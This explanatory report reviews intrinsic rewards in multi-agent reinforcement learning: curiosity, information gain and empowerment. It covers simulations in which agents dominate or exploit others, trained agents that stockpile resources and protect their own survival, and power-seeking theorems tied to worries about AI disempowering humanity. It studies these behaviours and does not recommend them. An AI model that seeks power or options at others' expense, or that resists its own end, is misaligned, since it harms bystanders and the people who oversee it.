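# Intrinsic rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning and the harms they can cause

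## What are intrinsic rewards, and what changes when several agents share an environment?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or robot that makes decisions) learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. The reward usually comes from a task, as with points in a game or a signal that a robot has reached its goal. An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes from its own experience or abilities. For example, an agent may reward itself for encountering something its model failed to predict, for learning something, or for keeping many options open. Researchers designed most of these rewards for a single agent alone in its environment. When several agents share the environment, the same reward can lead an agent to get in another's way, and it can let other agents steer the agent that pursues it. Nearly all the evidence on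 this comes from small simulations and games.

### Learning from reward, alone and in company

The standard model of a single learner is the Markov decision process, which *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) describes as a loop. At each time step the agent is in a state, takes an action, and receives a new state and a number, the reward. A transition function, P(s' | s, a), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to raise the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

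In this model, everything except the agent is part of the transition function, so people and other robots are represented in the same way as gravity or the weather.

A Markov game models several agents, and each agent i has its own set of actions, policy and reward function rᵢ. The transition function becomes P(s' | s, a₁, …, aₙ), so the next state depends on the current state and every agent's action. For example, when two delivery robots share a narrow corridor, "forward" moves the first robot one cell only if the second does not step into the same cell, so the first robot's action alone does not determine where it ends up.

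### Why designers add intrinsic rewards

Many tasks give rewards too rarely for an agent to learn by trial and error. Aubret and colleagues give the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* as the usual example. The player gets a reward only for finding an object or reaching the exit of a room, which takes a long sequence of correct moves. An agent that moves more or less at random almost never gets that far, so it has almost no rewards to learn from. A designer can write extra rewards by hand for progress, but this takes expert knowledge and often produces unexpected errors.

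*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) used a navigation task in a nine-room map built on the game *Doom*. The agent receives +1 for finding a vest and zero for everything else. The shortest route from the farthest room takes about 350 steps, and the episode ends after 2,100. Pathak and colleagues found that a reward for curiosity let the agent reach the vest with far fewer interactions than the task reward alone.

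Sometimes nobody has yet said what the goal will be. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would rather own one even with no bottle in front of them, because it leaves them better prepared. A reward for being prepared could guide an agent before it has a task. It could also guide an agent when the designers would rather not have it guess what someone wants, as with an assistant trained on a person's empowerment.

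The usual way to combine the two sources is to add them:

r = r_ext + β·r_int

Here r_ext is the extrinsic reward, which comes from the task, r_int is the intrinsic reward, and β is a number the designer picks to weight the intrinsic reward. When β is zero, the agent pursues only the task. The designer can also drop r_ext altogether. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) did this in 54 standard test environments, and the agents got surprisingly good scores in many of the games.

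The sum is a different objective from the task, and *Individual Contributions as Intrinsic Exploration Scaffolds for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this as a drawback of the method. On the *Doom* map, an intrinsic reward averaging only 0.01 per step would add up to 21 over a full episode (ignoring discounting), compared with 1 for finding the vest. Since finding the vest also ends the episode, an agent could collect more total reward by never finding it. The design relies on curiosity fading as the map becomes familiar, but it may not fade if the environment contains things that stay unfamiliar, which can include other agents.

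### Three families of intrinsic reward

**Curiosity** pays the agent for reaching states that its own model predicts badly or has rarely seen. In the version of Pathak and colleagues, a neural network called the forward model takes the current state and the chosen action and predicts the next state. The reward is the squared distance between the prediction and what then happens:

r_int = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s') − φ(s')‖²

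φ(s') is a compressed description of the next state, φ̂(s') is the forward model's prediction of that description, and η is a scaling factor. A robot that opens a cupboard for the first time earns a good deal, because its model had no idea what was inside. By the tenth time it earns almost nothing.

The compression matters because no model can predict every pixel of a scene such as leaves moving in a breeze. Pathak and colleagues use this example to show that a reward based on raw pixels would keep an agent watching the leaves indefinitely, in what they call a curiosity trap. They therefore trained a second network to guess the agent's action from the states before and after it, and used the features that network learned. Those features need not encode the leaves, which the agent's actions do not affect. This is only a partial remedy. Burda and colleagues later showed that prediction-based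 rewards have limits in random environments, where a curious agent is drawn to randomness it can never learn to predict. This weakness is better known as the noisy TV problem.

**Information gain** pays for learning instead of surprise, and its definition needs two quantities from information theory. The entropy of an uncertain quantity X, written H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures in bits how uncertain it is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely outcomes have 2. Mutual information measures how many bits one variable reveals about another:

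I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The last term is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. The roll of a fair die has an entropy of about 2.58 bits. Learning that the result is even leaves three equally likely results, which have an entropy of about 1.58 bits, so it reduces the uncertainty by 1 bit. If X and Y are independent, the mutual information is zero.

The reward for information gain is the fall in the agent's uncertainty about some unknown quantity Θ after an observation:

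r_int = H(Θ before the observation) − H(Θ after it)

The average of this quantity over the outcomes that the agent's model allows equals the mutual information between Θ and the next state. Suppose a robot's model gives equal odds to a door being locked or unlocked, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. Trying the handle reduces the uncertainty to zero and earns a reward of 1 bit, and trying it again earns no further reward.

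*VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) takes Θ to be the parameters of the agent's model of how the world responds to its actions. Calculating the information gain exactly is infeasible for a large neural network, so VIME approximates it by how much the probability distribution over the parameters changes at each update. In the control tasks, a simulated car earned +1 only for escaping a valley, and a simulated cheetah earned +1 only for running forward more than five units. Agents that explored through random noise almost never reached the goal, while agents with the information-gain reward did significantly better.

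An agent that already knows a coin is fair will still mispredict half of all tosses, so a reward for prediction error never fades. A reward for information gain would be zero, because the agent learns nothing new about the coin. In theory, information gain is therefore immune to the noisy-TV problem. In practice, this depends on how well the agent can distinguish what it can learn from what it cannot, and in 2017 Pathak and colleagues thought that nobody had a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress.

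**Empowerment** pays for neither surprise nor learning. It is the largest mutual information that an agent could create between its actions and its own future states:

𝔈(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S' | s)

The maximum is taken over all probability distributions p(a) over the available actions, or over sequences of actions if the designer looks several steps ahead. The mutual information expands to H(S' | s) − H(S' | A, s). *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this decomposition to explain which behaviour the reward encourages. The first term is high when many different future states are possible. The second subtracts the uncertainty about the future state that remains once the agent has acted. An agent therefore scores well where it has many options and each has a predictable result.

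When nothing is random, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Salge and colleagues show this with a maze of ten by ten cells in which an agent can step in four directions or wait. Over five steps, empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the worst cell, from which the agent can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the best, from which it can reach 46. An agent that follows this reward moves out of dead ends and towards junctions, and then has no further reason to explore. Salge and colleagues therefore present empowerment as a complement to curiosity that identifies good places to be once the agent knows how the world works.

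Only changes that the agent can sense contribute to its empowerment. In another grid world that Salge and colleagues review, the agent can push a box. If the agent's sensors register the box, empowerment is higher near it, because pushing it creates new situations that the agent can tell apart. If they do not, empowerment is the same as it would be without the box.

### Potential and effective empowerment

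Empowerment as defined above concerns what an agent could do. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes the calculation as removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that is left. A second quantity uses the same mutual information without the maximisation, and is calculated from the behaviour that the agent actually follows or that the researcher assumes. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls the first potential empowerment and the second effective empowerment, and illustrates the difference with a hiker. Potential empowerment is highest at the summit, where trails lead down on every side. Effective empowerment is high when the hiker actually takes different trails down on different days.

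An agent in a grid cell can move north, south, east or west, but stays where it is if something blocks the cell it tries to enter. When all four neighbouring cells are free, its four actions have four distinct outcomes, so its potential empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the cells are blocked, two of the actions leave the agent in place, so there are only three distinct outcomes and potential empowerment falls to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. If all four are blocked, the agent can still choose any of the four actions, but they all leave it in place, so its potential empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

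| Blocked neighbouring cells | Distinct outcomes | Potential empowerment | Effective, choosing all four actions equally often | Effective, always choosing north |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.58 bits | 1.5 bits | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 bit | 0.81 bits | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two cells blocked, an agent that picks its four actions equally often stays put half the time. Its three outcomes have probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼, which gives 1.5 bits. Empowerment is defined as the maximum over all ways of choosing actions, which here is 1.58 bits. The agent reaches it by choosing the two blocked moves less often, so that all three outcomes are equally likely. The last column shows a problem with effective empowerment, which is zero for an agent that always goes north, even on open ground, because an action that never varies carries no information. In a world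 without randomness, it is also zero for any other agent with a settled plan.

Researchers sometimes conflate effective and potential empowerment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses effective empowerment and illustrates it with two agents in locked rooms, one of whom has a key. It assigns the agent with the key a higher value even if that agent chooses not to leave. This fits potential empowerment, but under a policy that never uses the key, the key adds nothing to the mutual information and so does not raise effective empowerment. Readers of any result therefore have to check whether a fall in effective empowerment means that an agent has lost options or only that its behaviour has become more regular.

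Potential empowerment can stand in for unstated goals to a limited extent. Ji and colleagues prove that, in environments with finitely many states, high potential empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to a randomly drawn reward function, provided the draw doesn't favor some directions over others. Without that condition the guarantee fails, and a highly empowered state may not help with any of the tasks that arise.

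Until recently, work on maximising potential empowerment hardly went beyond small worlds like these. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimated potential empowerment from the number of distinguishable skills an agent can carry out from a given state, and used the estimate as the reward in a version of Crafter, a survival game similar to *Minecraft*. With that reward, agents learned to make tools and to build shelters at night, when enemies appear. The researchers had to choose what the agent should control, and chose its inventory. If they had chosen its health, for instance, the ability to make its own health worse would have counted as a skill. These agents, too, learned without other learners around them.

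### What other agents change

Other agents become part of what an agent has to predict. Pathak and colleagues sort everything that can change an agent's observations into three groups: things the agent controls, things it can't control but that affect it, and things that it neither controls nor is affected by. A good curiosity reward should ignore the third group, which includes moving leaves. Their example of the second group, which the agent should model, is a vehicle driven by another agent. But they also list other agents as distractions when their movements are hard to predict and irrelevant to the goal. The same agent can be worth modelling at one moment and a distraction at another, so filtering other agents out of the reward is not a general solution.

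Other agents also affect how much an agent can control. For example, suppose a lamp has a switch at each end of a staircase, and flipping either switch turns the lamp on or off. An agent stands at each switch, and the first agent can see only the lamp. If the second agent leaves its switch alone, the first agent's two actions lead to two distinct outcomes, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. If the second agent acts at the same moment as the first and flips its switch at random with probability 1/2, the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off whatever the first agent does, so the first agent's empowerment is zero. If that probability is 1/4, its empowerment is about 0.19 bits. The wiring and the first agent's abilities are the same in all three cases. If the first agent can also see the second switch, its empowerment returns to 1 bit, because the lamp and switch together reveal what its own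 action did.

Even potential empowerment, then, which ignores how an agent itself behaves, depends on how its neighbours behave. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines the empowerment of a person working beside a robot by scoring the person's options against the environment with the robot's actions averaged in. The person's empowerment therefore changes when the robot's policy changes, even if the person does nothing.

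The other agents are also learning. A robot may learn that it passes another robot fastest by keeping left, but this works only until the other robot learns a different way to pass. This problem is called non-stationarity. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that an agent's expected return can change because others have updated their policies, even if its own policy and the rules of the environment stay fixed. The mathematical guarantees that single-agent algorithms will settle on a good policy no longer hold. *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this a moving target, since the best policy for one agent shifts as the others change theirs.

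Intrinsic rewards add a second source of change. The extrinsic reward for finding the vest stays at +1 throughout training, but a curiosity reward depends on a model that is itself learning, so the reward for the same event shrinks over time. *Individual Contributions as Intrinsic Exploration Scaffolds for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* points out that this makes the training objective more non-stationary. When other agents are also learning, the two effects can reinforce each other. A neighbour that keeps changing its behaviour keeps producing prediction errors, so a curiosity reward that would have faded if the agent were alone may not fade.

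The most important change for safety is that an agent's actions can now affect others, and none of the three formulas has a term for those effects. Each refers only to one agent's model, uncertainty or options. Klyubin and colleagues deliberately defined empowerment this way because they wanted a quantity that an organism could work out from its own actions and sensors, without relying on what other agents or an all-knowing observer might detect. That simplification is reasonable for a bacterium in a sugar solution. But they also mention that a chimpanzee's social status in its group widens its options, and one animal often gains status at another's expense, while the formula counts only the gain.

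Yang and colleagues borrow the term "externality" from economics, where it means a cost that falls on someone outside a decision. Their setting has a user, an assistant trained to help that user, and a bystander who shares the environment but whom the assistant is not trained to help. In one of their examples, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. The assistant can harm the colleagues who now have nowhere to meet without having a hostile aim or any representation of them. Its reward does not include their lost flexibility, so training gives the assistant no incentive to stop.

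### Harm done to others, and exploitation by others

These changes lead to two kinds of failure, which require different evidence. The first is harm, where the agent with the intrinsic reward does well by its own measure but leaves someone else worse off. An agent that stays at a junction because many routes meet there may leave another agent with two blocked cells, and so with 1.58 bits instead of 2. To establish harm, a researcher has to measure the other party's situation and compare it with what it would have been otherwise. Yang and colleagues compare the trained assistant with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, in the same environment with the same user and bystander. The choice of reference can decide the result, because a bystander may be worse off with the trained assistant than with an idle one, but better off than with a clumsy one.

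In exploitation, the agent that pursues the intrinsic reward is the one harmed, because another agent takes advantage of that reward. A curious agent can get stuck watching leaves in the breeze because their movement is unpredictable, even though nobody arranged them. Another agent that could produce unpredictable movement at will, and that gained from keeping a curious rival busy, would have a reason to set the same trap deliberately. The harm can be measured by comparing the curious agent's performance on its own task with and without the other agent's interference. Its intrinsic reward is not a reliable measure, because it may be at its highest while the trap is working.

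## What do agents do to each other when each maximises its own empowerment?

Agents that each maximise their own empowerment may cooperate, stay apart or restrict one another. The outcome depends on how strongly each agent's actions affect what the others can control, and on whether one agent is much stronger than the rest. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed empowerment as a near-universal utility function that designers would not have to rework for every new task. Within two years, two of them were testing the idea on groups of agents.

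### Sharing a grid

Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2007), in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, began with two L-shaped agents on an eight-by-eight grid whose edges wrap around. Each agent could move one cell at a time, and a move that would make them overlap had no effect. The researchers varied the agents' size and how much each could sense of the other's position, from nothing to all six bits.

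Sensing the other agent raised empowerment only when the agents' bodies could collide, and each extra bit of information then raised it further. Larger bodies raised it too, up to the point where the agents blocked each other most of the time. A likely reason is that an agent can influence one more thing if it can block the other agent and see where that agent ends up. Some of the gain in empowerment would then be control over the other agent's movements.

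In a second experiment, between one and about a hundred agents moved at random on a larger grid, each sensing only how many others were nearby. Empowerment was lowest when the grid was almost empty, because a lone agent senses no others wherever it goes, and when it was almost full, because an agent in a packed crowd cannot move. It peaked in between.

In the third experiment, a thousand agents on a 100-by-100 grid moved towards whichever sensor readings had offered the most empowerment so far, and the researchers recalculated the values after every million moves. The agents formed dense clusters, some with a ring of agents around them like a membrane. These structures lasted for a while before others replaced them. Empowerment rose as the clusters formed, though it stayed below 0.01 bits throughout. Capdepuy and colleagues pooled their statistics over all the agents, so it is unclear whether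 those at the centre of a cluster lost empowerment while the average rose.

Five years later, in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012) asked how many bits two agents can write into a shared environment in a single step. They treat the environment as a channel with two senders. One of their examples has the same structure as the lamp with two switches. The lamp can carry only 1 bit, so the more of it one agent controls, the less the other can. If the agents share a signal indicating whose turn it is, they can divide that bit between them in any proportion.

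Their spatial example puts two agents on a line, where each can step left, step right or stay. If both try to enter the same empty cell, one of them, chosen at random, gets it. The table gives the total number of bits the pair can write into the world.

| Starting position | Acting independently | Coordinating |
|---|---|---|
| Touching | 2.5 bits | 2.58 bits |
| One empty cell between them | 2.92 bits | 3 bits |
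| Two empty cells between them | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |

When the agents are two cells apart, their nine combinations of moves have nine distinct outcomes. When they touch, only six outcomes are possible, because several combinations leave both agents where they were. Coordination recovers little of this loss, but it can matter more elsewhere. Across about 1.5 million small channels that the researchers sampled, it raised total empowerment by up to a factor of two.

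Capdepuy and colleagues expected that agents driven by empowerment would either coordinate spontaneously or move to where they no longer interfere with each other. They calculated what was possible in one step but did not simulate agents choosing between coordinating and moving apart. Their two agents also had equal abilities, so the analysis left out a third possibility, that a stronger agent overrides a weaker one.

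### One agent's control is another's noise

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extended the calculation to agents that move continuously and differ in strength. The method has five steps, which are carried out at each moment.

1. **Predict.** The program works out what would happen over a short horizon if no agent did anything. It then calculates how a small push by each agent would change each agent's state at the end of that horizon. This is a linearisation: it replaces the true dynamics with a straight-line approximation that holds for small pushes.
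2. **Separate signal from interference.** Each agent n has a sensor that picks out the part of its own future state that counts. What it senses is then

   Yₙ = Gₙₙuₙ + Σ Gₙₘuₘ + noise, summing over all other agents m

Here uₙ is agent n's sequence of actions and Gₙₘ is the effect of agent m's actions on what agent n senses. The first term is agent n's signal, and the sum is interference, which the method treats as extra noise.
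3. **Divide the budget.** Each agent has a limited budget for the size of its actions. A standard procedure called water-filling allocates most of the budget to the directions in which the agent's actions stand out best from the noise, and none to those where they hardly register.
4. **Repeat until nothing changes.** When one agent redistributes its budget, the noise that the others face changes, so they recalculate. The process stops at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can raise its own empowerment by changing only its own distribution.
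5. **Act.** Each agent takes the action that most increases its own empowerment at the next moment, assuming that the others do nothing.

The equilibrium in the fourth step concerns hypothetical actions, which the method uses only to measure what each agent could do. The actions the agents then take are not guaranteed to be in equilibrium.

With a single action and a single sensed quantity, the calculation reduces to the standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel:

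𝔈 = ½ · log₂(1 + P/(N + I))

P is the strength of the agent's own actions, N is the background noise and I is the interference from other agents. If P = 3 and N = 1, an agent with no interference has an empowerment of ½ · log₂(1 + 3/1) = 1 bit. If a second agent of the same strength is present and its actions reach the first agent's sensor undiminished, then I = 3 and the first agent's empowerment falls to ½ · log₂(1 + 3/4), or about 0.40 bits. By symmetry, so does the second's. Both lose empowerment, though their actions are as strong as before, because the actions each agent uses to control its own future are noise to the other.

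Suppose the second agent grows stronger and its P rises from 3 to 12. Its empowerment rises from 0.40 bits to 1 bit, and the first agent's falls from 0.40 bits to 0.15. The second agent would have the same reason to grow stronger even if the first were not there.

If the two equal agents took turns, each would have 1 bit on its own turn and nothing on the other's. Its average would be 0.5 bits, more than the 0.40 it has when both act all the time. But an agent that also acts on its neighbour's turn gains 0.40 bits there and loses nothing itself, so each has a reason to break the arrangement. At the Nash equilibrium, both act all the time and are worse off than if they took turns.

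### Two pendulums and a flock

Shah and colleagues first tested the method on two pendulums side by side, with an elastic tendon joining their tips. Each agent could apply torque only at its own hinge and sense only its own angle. A pendulum has the most empowerment when upright, because a slight push can then send it far to either side. They varied each agent's maximum torque, calculated empowerment over the next 1.3 seconds, and counted a pendulum as up if it came within one radian (about 57 degrees) of vertical.

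When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, holding the weaker one down through the tendon. When the two had similar strength, both could be upright together. Each then had high empowerment, though generally less than a dominant agent has when it alone is upright. With less than about 0.5 units of torque, neither agent got upright on its own.

The stronger agent harms its neighbour without having any aim concerning it. Researchers have deliberately built other agents to lower another's empowerment, and the weaker pendulum ends up in much the same position as the targets of those agents. Equally strong agents also cooperate without goodwill, because neither is strong enough to keep the other down.

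The researchers then had the right-hand agent choose its actions to maximise the left-hand agent's empowerment, much as some proposed assistants would maximise a person's. They call this the altruistic policy. The left-hand agent now reached the upright position over a much wider range of torques, including some at which it could not have lifted itself. The more torque the helper had, the weaker the agent it could help. With the same strength and the same tendon, a strong agent can therefore hold a weak one down or lift it up, depending on whose empowerment the strong agent maximises.

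The second system was a flock of 125 simulated particles moving at constant speed. It builds on the Vicsek model, a standard flocking model in which each particle steers towards the average heading of its neighbours. Shah and colleagues also let each particle control how fast it turns, and its sensor registers only its own heading. In the ordinary Vicsek model, the particles soon aligned and their average empowerment fell steadily. The order parameter, which is 1 when all headings agree and close to 0 when they cancel out, approached 1.

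When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the order parameter stayed near zero and average empowerment stayed well above that of the ordinary flock. Starting from random headings, the agents gathered into a band in which two streams flowed in opposite directions. A plausible explanation is that the steering rule soon cancels an agent's turn when its neighbours share a heading, but the turn has a more lasting effect when they point both ways. The researchers did not test this explanation separately.

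Here selfish maximisation left the average agent better off than the ordinary steering rule did. Agents that maximise only their own empowerment therefore do not always harm others, although some of the 125 agents could have lost out even as the average rose. The altruistic version distributed control far less evenly. In a flock of 100, one agent maximised its own empowerment and the other 99 maximised that agent's. The 99 lined up with each other while the favoured agent moved against them. Its empowerment rose because the others gave up their freedom to choose a direction.

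Both systems are simple, and the method needs a mathematical model of the dynamics, which it linearises at every step. The agents do not learn, so the experiments show that dominance can follow from the objective itself, without any error in training. They do not show how often it would arise among agents that have to learn about each other.

### Why the choice of sensor matters

*Intrinsically motivated collective motion* (Charlesworth and Turner, 2019) describes an earlier model with nearly the same objective that produced the opposite kind of flock. In it, 50 disc-shaped agents move on an unbounded plane. Each sees the others through a retina of 40 sensors, which register only whether something blocks the view in their direction. At every step an agent can keep its speed, speed up, slow down, or turn 15 degrees left or right. It looks four steps ahead, counts how many different views each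 choice could lead to, and takes the choice with the most. This is closely related to empowerment maximisation, which in a world without randomness also amounts to counting the different states an agent can reach.

These agents stayed together and flew in almost the same direction, with an order parameter of about 0.98. Collisions were rare, a hundred to a thousand times less frequent than in a control case. An agent stops counting views along any path on which it expects a collision. Charlesworth and Turner did not directly program the agents to group, align or avoid each other. Lining up is compatible with seeking variety because the agents count future views, and within a close, orderly group a small change of speed or direction rearranges the whole view.

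Mann and Garnett (2014) had reached a similar conclusion in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*. In their more abstract model, agents can often keep the most future paths open by staying in a group. Charlesworth and Turner point out that this model covers a group decision and does not simulate how individuals move.

The sensors explain much of the contrast with the opposing streams. Charlesworth and Turner's agents can see only each other, so an agent that left the group on an empty plane would soon see nothing and, by its own measure, have no options. An agent in Shah and colleagues' flock senses its own heading, and its neighbours interfere with it. The objectives are almost the same, but neighbours increase an agent's empowerment in the first case and reduce it in the second.

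The second flock also differs in having a built-in steering rule and a space that wraps around, and nobody has swapped the sensors while holding the rest constant. A cleaner comparison comes from a single agent. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues placed a simulated four-legged robot in a walled arena with a ball. When they defined its empowerment over everything it could sense, including its joint angles, it walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there, away from the walls. When they defined it over the ball's position alone, the robot went to the ball, and its skills consisted of kicking and dribbling it in different directions. By the same reasoning, a designer who included another agent's position in the definition would give the first agent a reason to push the other one around.

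Charlesworth and Turner's flock broke into smaller groups when the agents started far apart or facing in many directions. In a variant where the agents predicted that the others would keep to a given level of order, the flock also broke up when that level was below about 0.9. An agent's estimate of its own options therefore depends on a forecast of how its neighbours will behave, and that forecast may be wrong.

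### Empowered agents in a larger world, and the question of safety

In the survival game Crafter, Ji and colleagues rewarded their agents only for empowerment over the inventory. After a billion steps, an agent typically completed seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, in an episode. The best earlier methods of exploration without a task reward reached about 5.5 with the same amount of training. Agents built up stocks of wood, saplings and other materials before they turned to crafting and mining. Early in training, they began building night shelters from plants and crafting tables. They also learned to dodge or kill the zombies and skeletons that attacked them.

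The objective also rewards self-preservation, since a dead agent has no options. The researchers also trained agents only on a reward for staying alive, and those agents learned to survive but did not learn the more complex crafting. The pursuit of options, and not just the need to survive, thus seems to lead agents to gather resources and tools. The achievement counts are averages over five training runs, but each of the main illustrations of building and fighting comes from a single run, so they show that the behaviour can occur but not how common it is.

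Researchers have long argued that keeping its options open protects an agent. Charlesworth and Turner suggest that an animal with many ways to reposition itself can better avoid or confuse a predator. They also compare their principle to chess, where the losing player feels their options shrink and the winner feels theirs grow. Both examples support the claim that high empowerment makes a state safe for the agent that has it, but in both the same state is bad for another party. The predator is less likely to catch its prey, and the chess winner has more freedom partly because the loser has pieces that can no longer move.

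Crafter's enemies, such as zombies, are scripted parts of the environment, so killing them harms no one and takes the agent only effort. If another learning agent or a person took their place, the reward as designed would be no different. The experiment included neither, so it doesn't show that empowered agents attack their rivals. But it does remove the reassurance that agents driven by empowerment hardly got beyond small grids.

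### What the power-seeking theorems add

The AI researcher Alex Turner and colleagues studied whether agents seek power even when nobody rewards them for it. In *Seeking Power is Often Robustly Instrumental in MDPs*, they defined POWER as, roughly, how well an agent could do on average over a wide range of possible goals. They proved that, under certain conditions on the environment, the best policies for most goals tend to choose actions that lead to more POWER. An agent rewarded for empowerment seeks options because they are its reward, but the theorems suggest that agents with ordinary tasks may behave similarly.

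Those results concern one agent. Stavrianos (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extended the definition with Turner as his mentor. Each player has a goal drawn from some distribution, and all players choose their actions once, at the same time. Player i's POWER is the best result it could expect if everyone else kept to their current strategies:

POWERᵢ(σ) = average over i's possible goals of [max over i's actions of i's expected reward, given the strategies σ of the others]

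The theorem covers constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, so one player's gain is a loss for the others. In these games, the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and it equals c if and only if their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

For example, suppose two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 point if the coins match, and the second wins 1 point if they differ, so their payoffs always sum to c = 1. If both always show heads, the first player can get 1 point by continuing to show heads, and the second could get 1 point by switching to tails. Each has a POWER of 1, for a total of 2, although only one of them can win. If both instead choose at random with equal odds, which is the equilibrium, neither can expect more than half a point whatever it does, so the total falls to 1. The extra POWER in the first case was the second player's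 unused chance to exploit the first.

Stavrianos generalises this into a principle of power-scarcity, that one agent's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense, and increasingly so as agents become more capable. A commenter on the article objected that the theorem only formalises the obvious, since when one side in a zero-sum game plays better, less is left for the other. Turner answered that he had not found it obvious, and had at first expected the players' total POWER to stay constant however badly they played.

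The general principle remains a conjecture. The theorem assumes complete conflict from the start, so it cannot show that conflict will arise. It also doesn't address whether the players seek POWER, and it covers only games in which each player moves once. Stavrianos suspected that players with identical goals could all have as much POWER as in their best case, which would mean that POWER isn't scarce for them. A follow-up, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), treats complete conflict and identical goals as the ends of a scale and looks for a measure of how far players' goals agree, to cover the cases in between.

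Empowerment lies in between. In the one-dimensional example, two equal agents have a total of 0.81 bits, while the unequal pair have 1.15, so the total is not constant. The linked pendulums can both be up or both be down. Whether one agent's gain is another's loss depends on the physical coupling and has to be worked out case by case.

*What power seeking theorems do not show*, by Thorstad, describes the worry behind this research as the possibility that artificial agents will acquire power and permanently disempower humanity in the process. A theorem about one-shot games of pure conflict is far from showing that this would happen. Turner later added a caution to the copy of Stavrianos's article on his website. He wrote that it is a mistake to think of reward as giving a trained system an incentive, because reward only determines how the system's internal workings change during training.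 Theorems about optimal policies may therefore describe trained systems poorly. This objection doesn't apply to the pendulums, because their controllers calculate empowerment and act to increase it at every step. It does apply to the agents in Crafter, which were trained and may have learned to pursue something other than their reward.

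## Can an assistant that empowers one person harm another?

An assistant that empowers one person can harm another, at least in simulation. Several research groups have trained assistants to raise a person's empowerment, and these assistants often helped that person. When one group added a second person to the environment, the assistant frequently left the second person with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant would have.

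### Helping without guessing the goal

Many assistants try to infer what a person wants from their actions, and then help with that. The inference can fail if people behave in ways that the assistant's model does not allow for, or if the true goal is missing from the goals it considers. *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a robot that infers goals wrongly concludes that they want B. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens both B and C, without knowing which one the person wants. It leaves A closed because the person cannot fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

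The empowerment objective also affects the kind of help a person gets. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot could carry the person to the far end or clear a path. The objective favours clearing the path, which leaves the person in charge of where to go.

Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in a grid world where a simulated person heads for a goal but cannot move the blocks in the way. The assistant can see and move the blocks but cannot see the goal. In the harder arrangement, four blocks enclose the person in the middle of the grid. The table shows the results of 100 trials with random goals, and the step counts exclude failed trials.

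| How the assistant chose its moves | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Inferred it from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Inferred it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred it, with every cell as a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximised the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so both stayed stuck. An empowerment-maximising assistant would have moved the block because it restricted the person. But when the list of candidate goals was short and correct, inference got the person to the goal in about half as many steps.

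Du and colleagues ran a test with human players in *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot could override the player's input when it estimated another action would be much better. It earned a reward for landing at the right site but could not see where the site was. Each of 20 participants played 50 rounds with this copilot and 50 with another that also earned a small bonus for empowerment. The average success rate was 17% without the bonus and 33% with it, a statistically significant difference. Participants said the empowerment copilot made parts of the game easier. They also rated their control higher with it, but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions asked.

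Empowerment would have taken too long to compute during play, so the program used a substitute as the bonus. It simulated ten random continuations from the current state and measured how widely the lander's final positions varied. In the NeurIPS reviews of *AvE* (2020), one referee asked what would happen if a wheelchair used this substitute. Using a pedestrian crossing almost always ends on the other side of the road, whereas jaywalking can end in many ways, so the substitute might favour jaywalking.

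The variance of a person's final position can substitute for empowerment only where most of the variation comes from the person's own actions. Suppose a person can choose to end up one metre to the left or one metre to the right. They have 1 bit of empowerment, and the variance of their final position under random choices is 1. If a gust of wind instead blows them to one of the same two positions at random, whatever they do, the variance is still 1 but their empowerment is zero.

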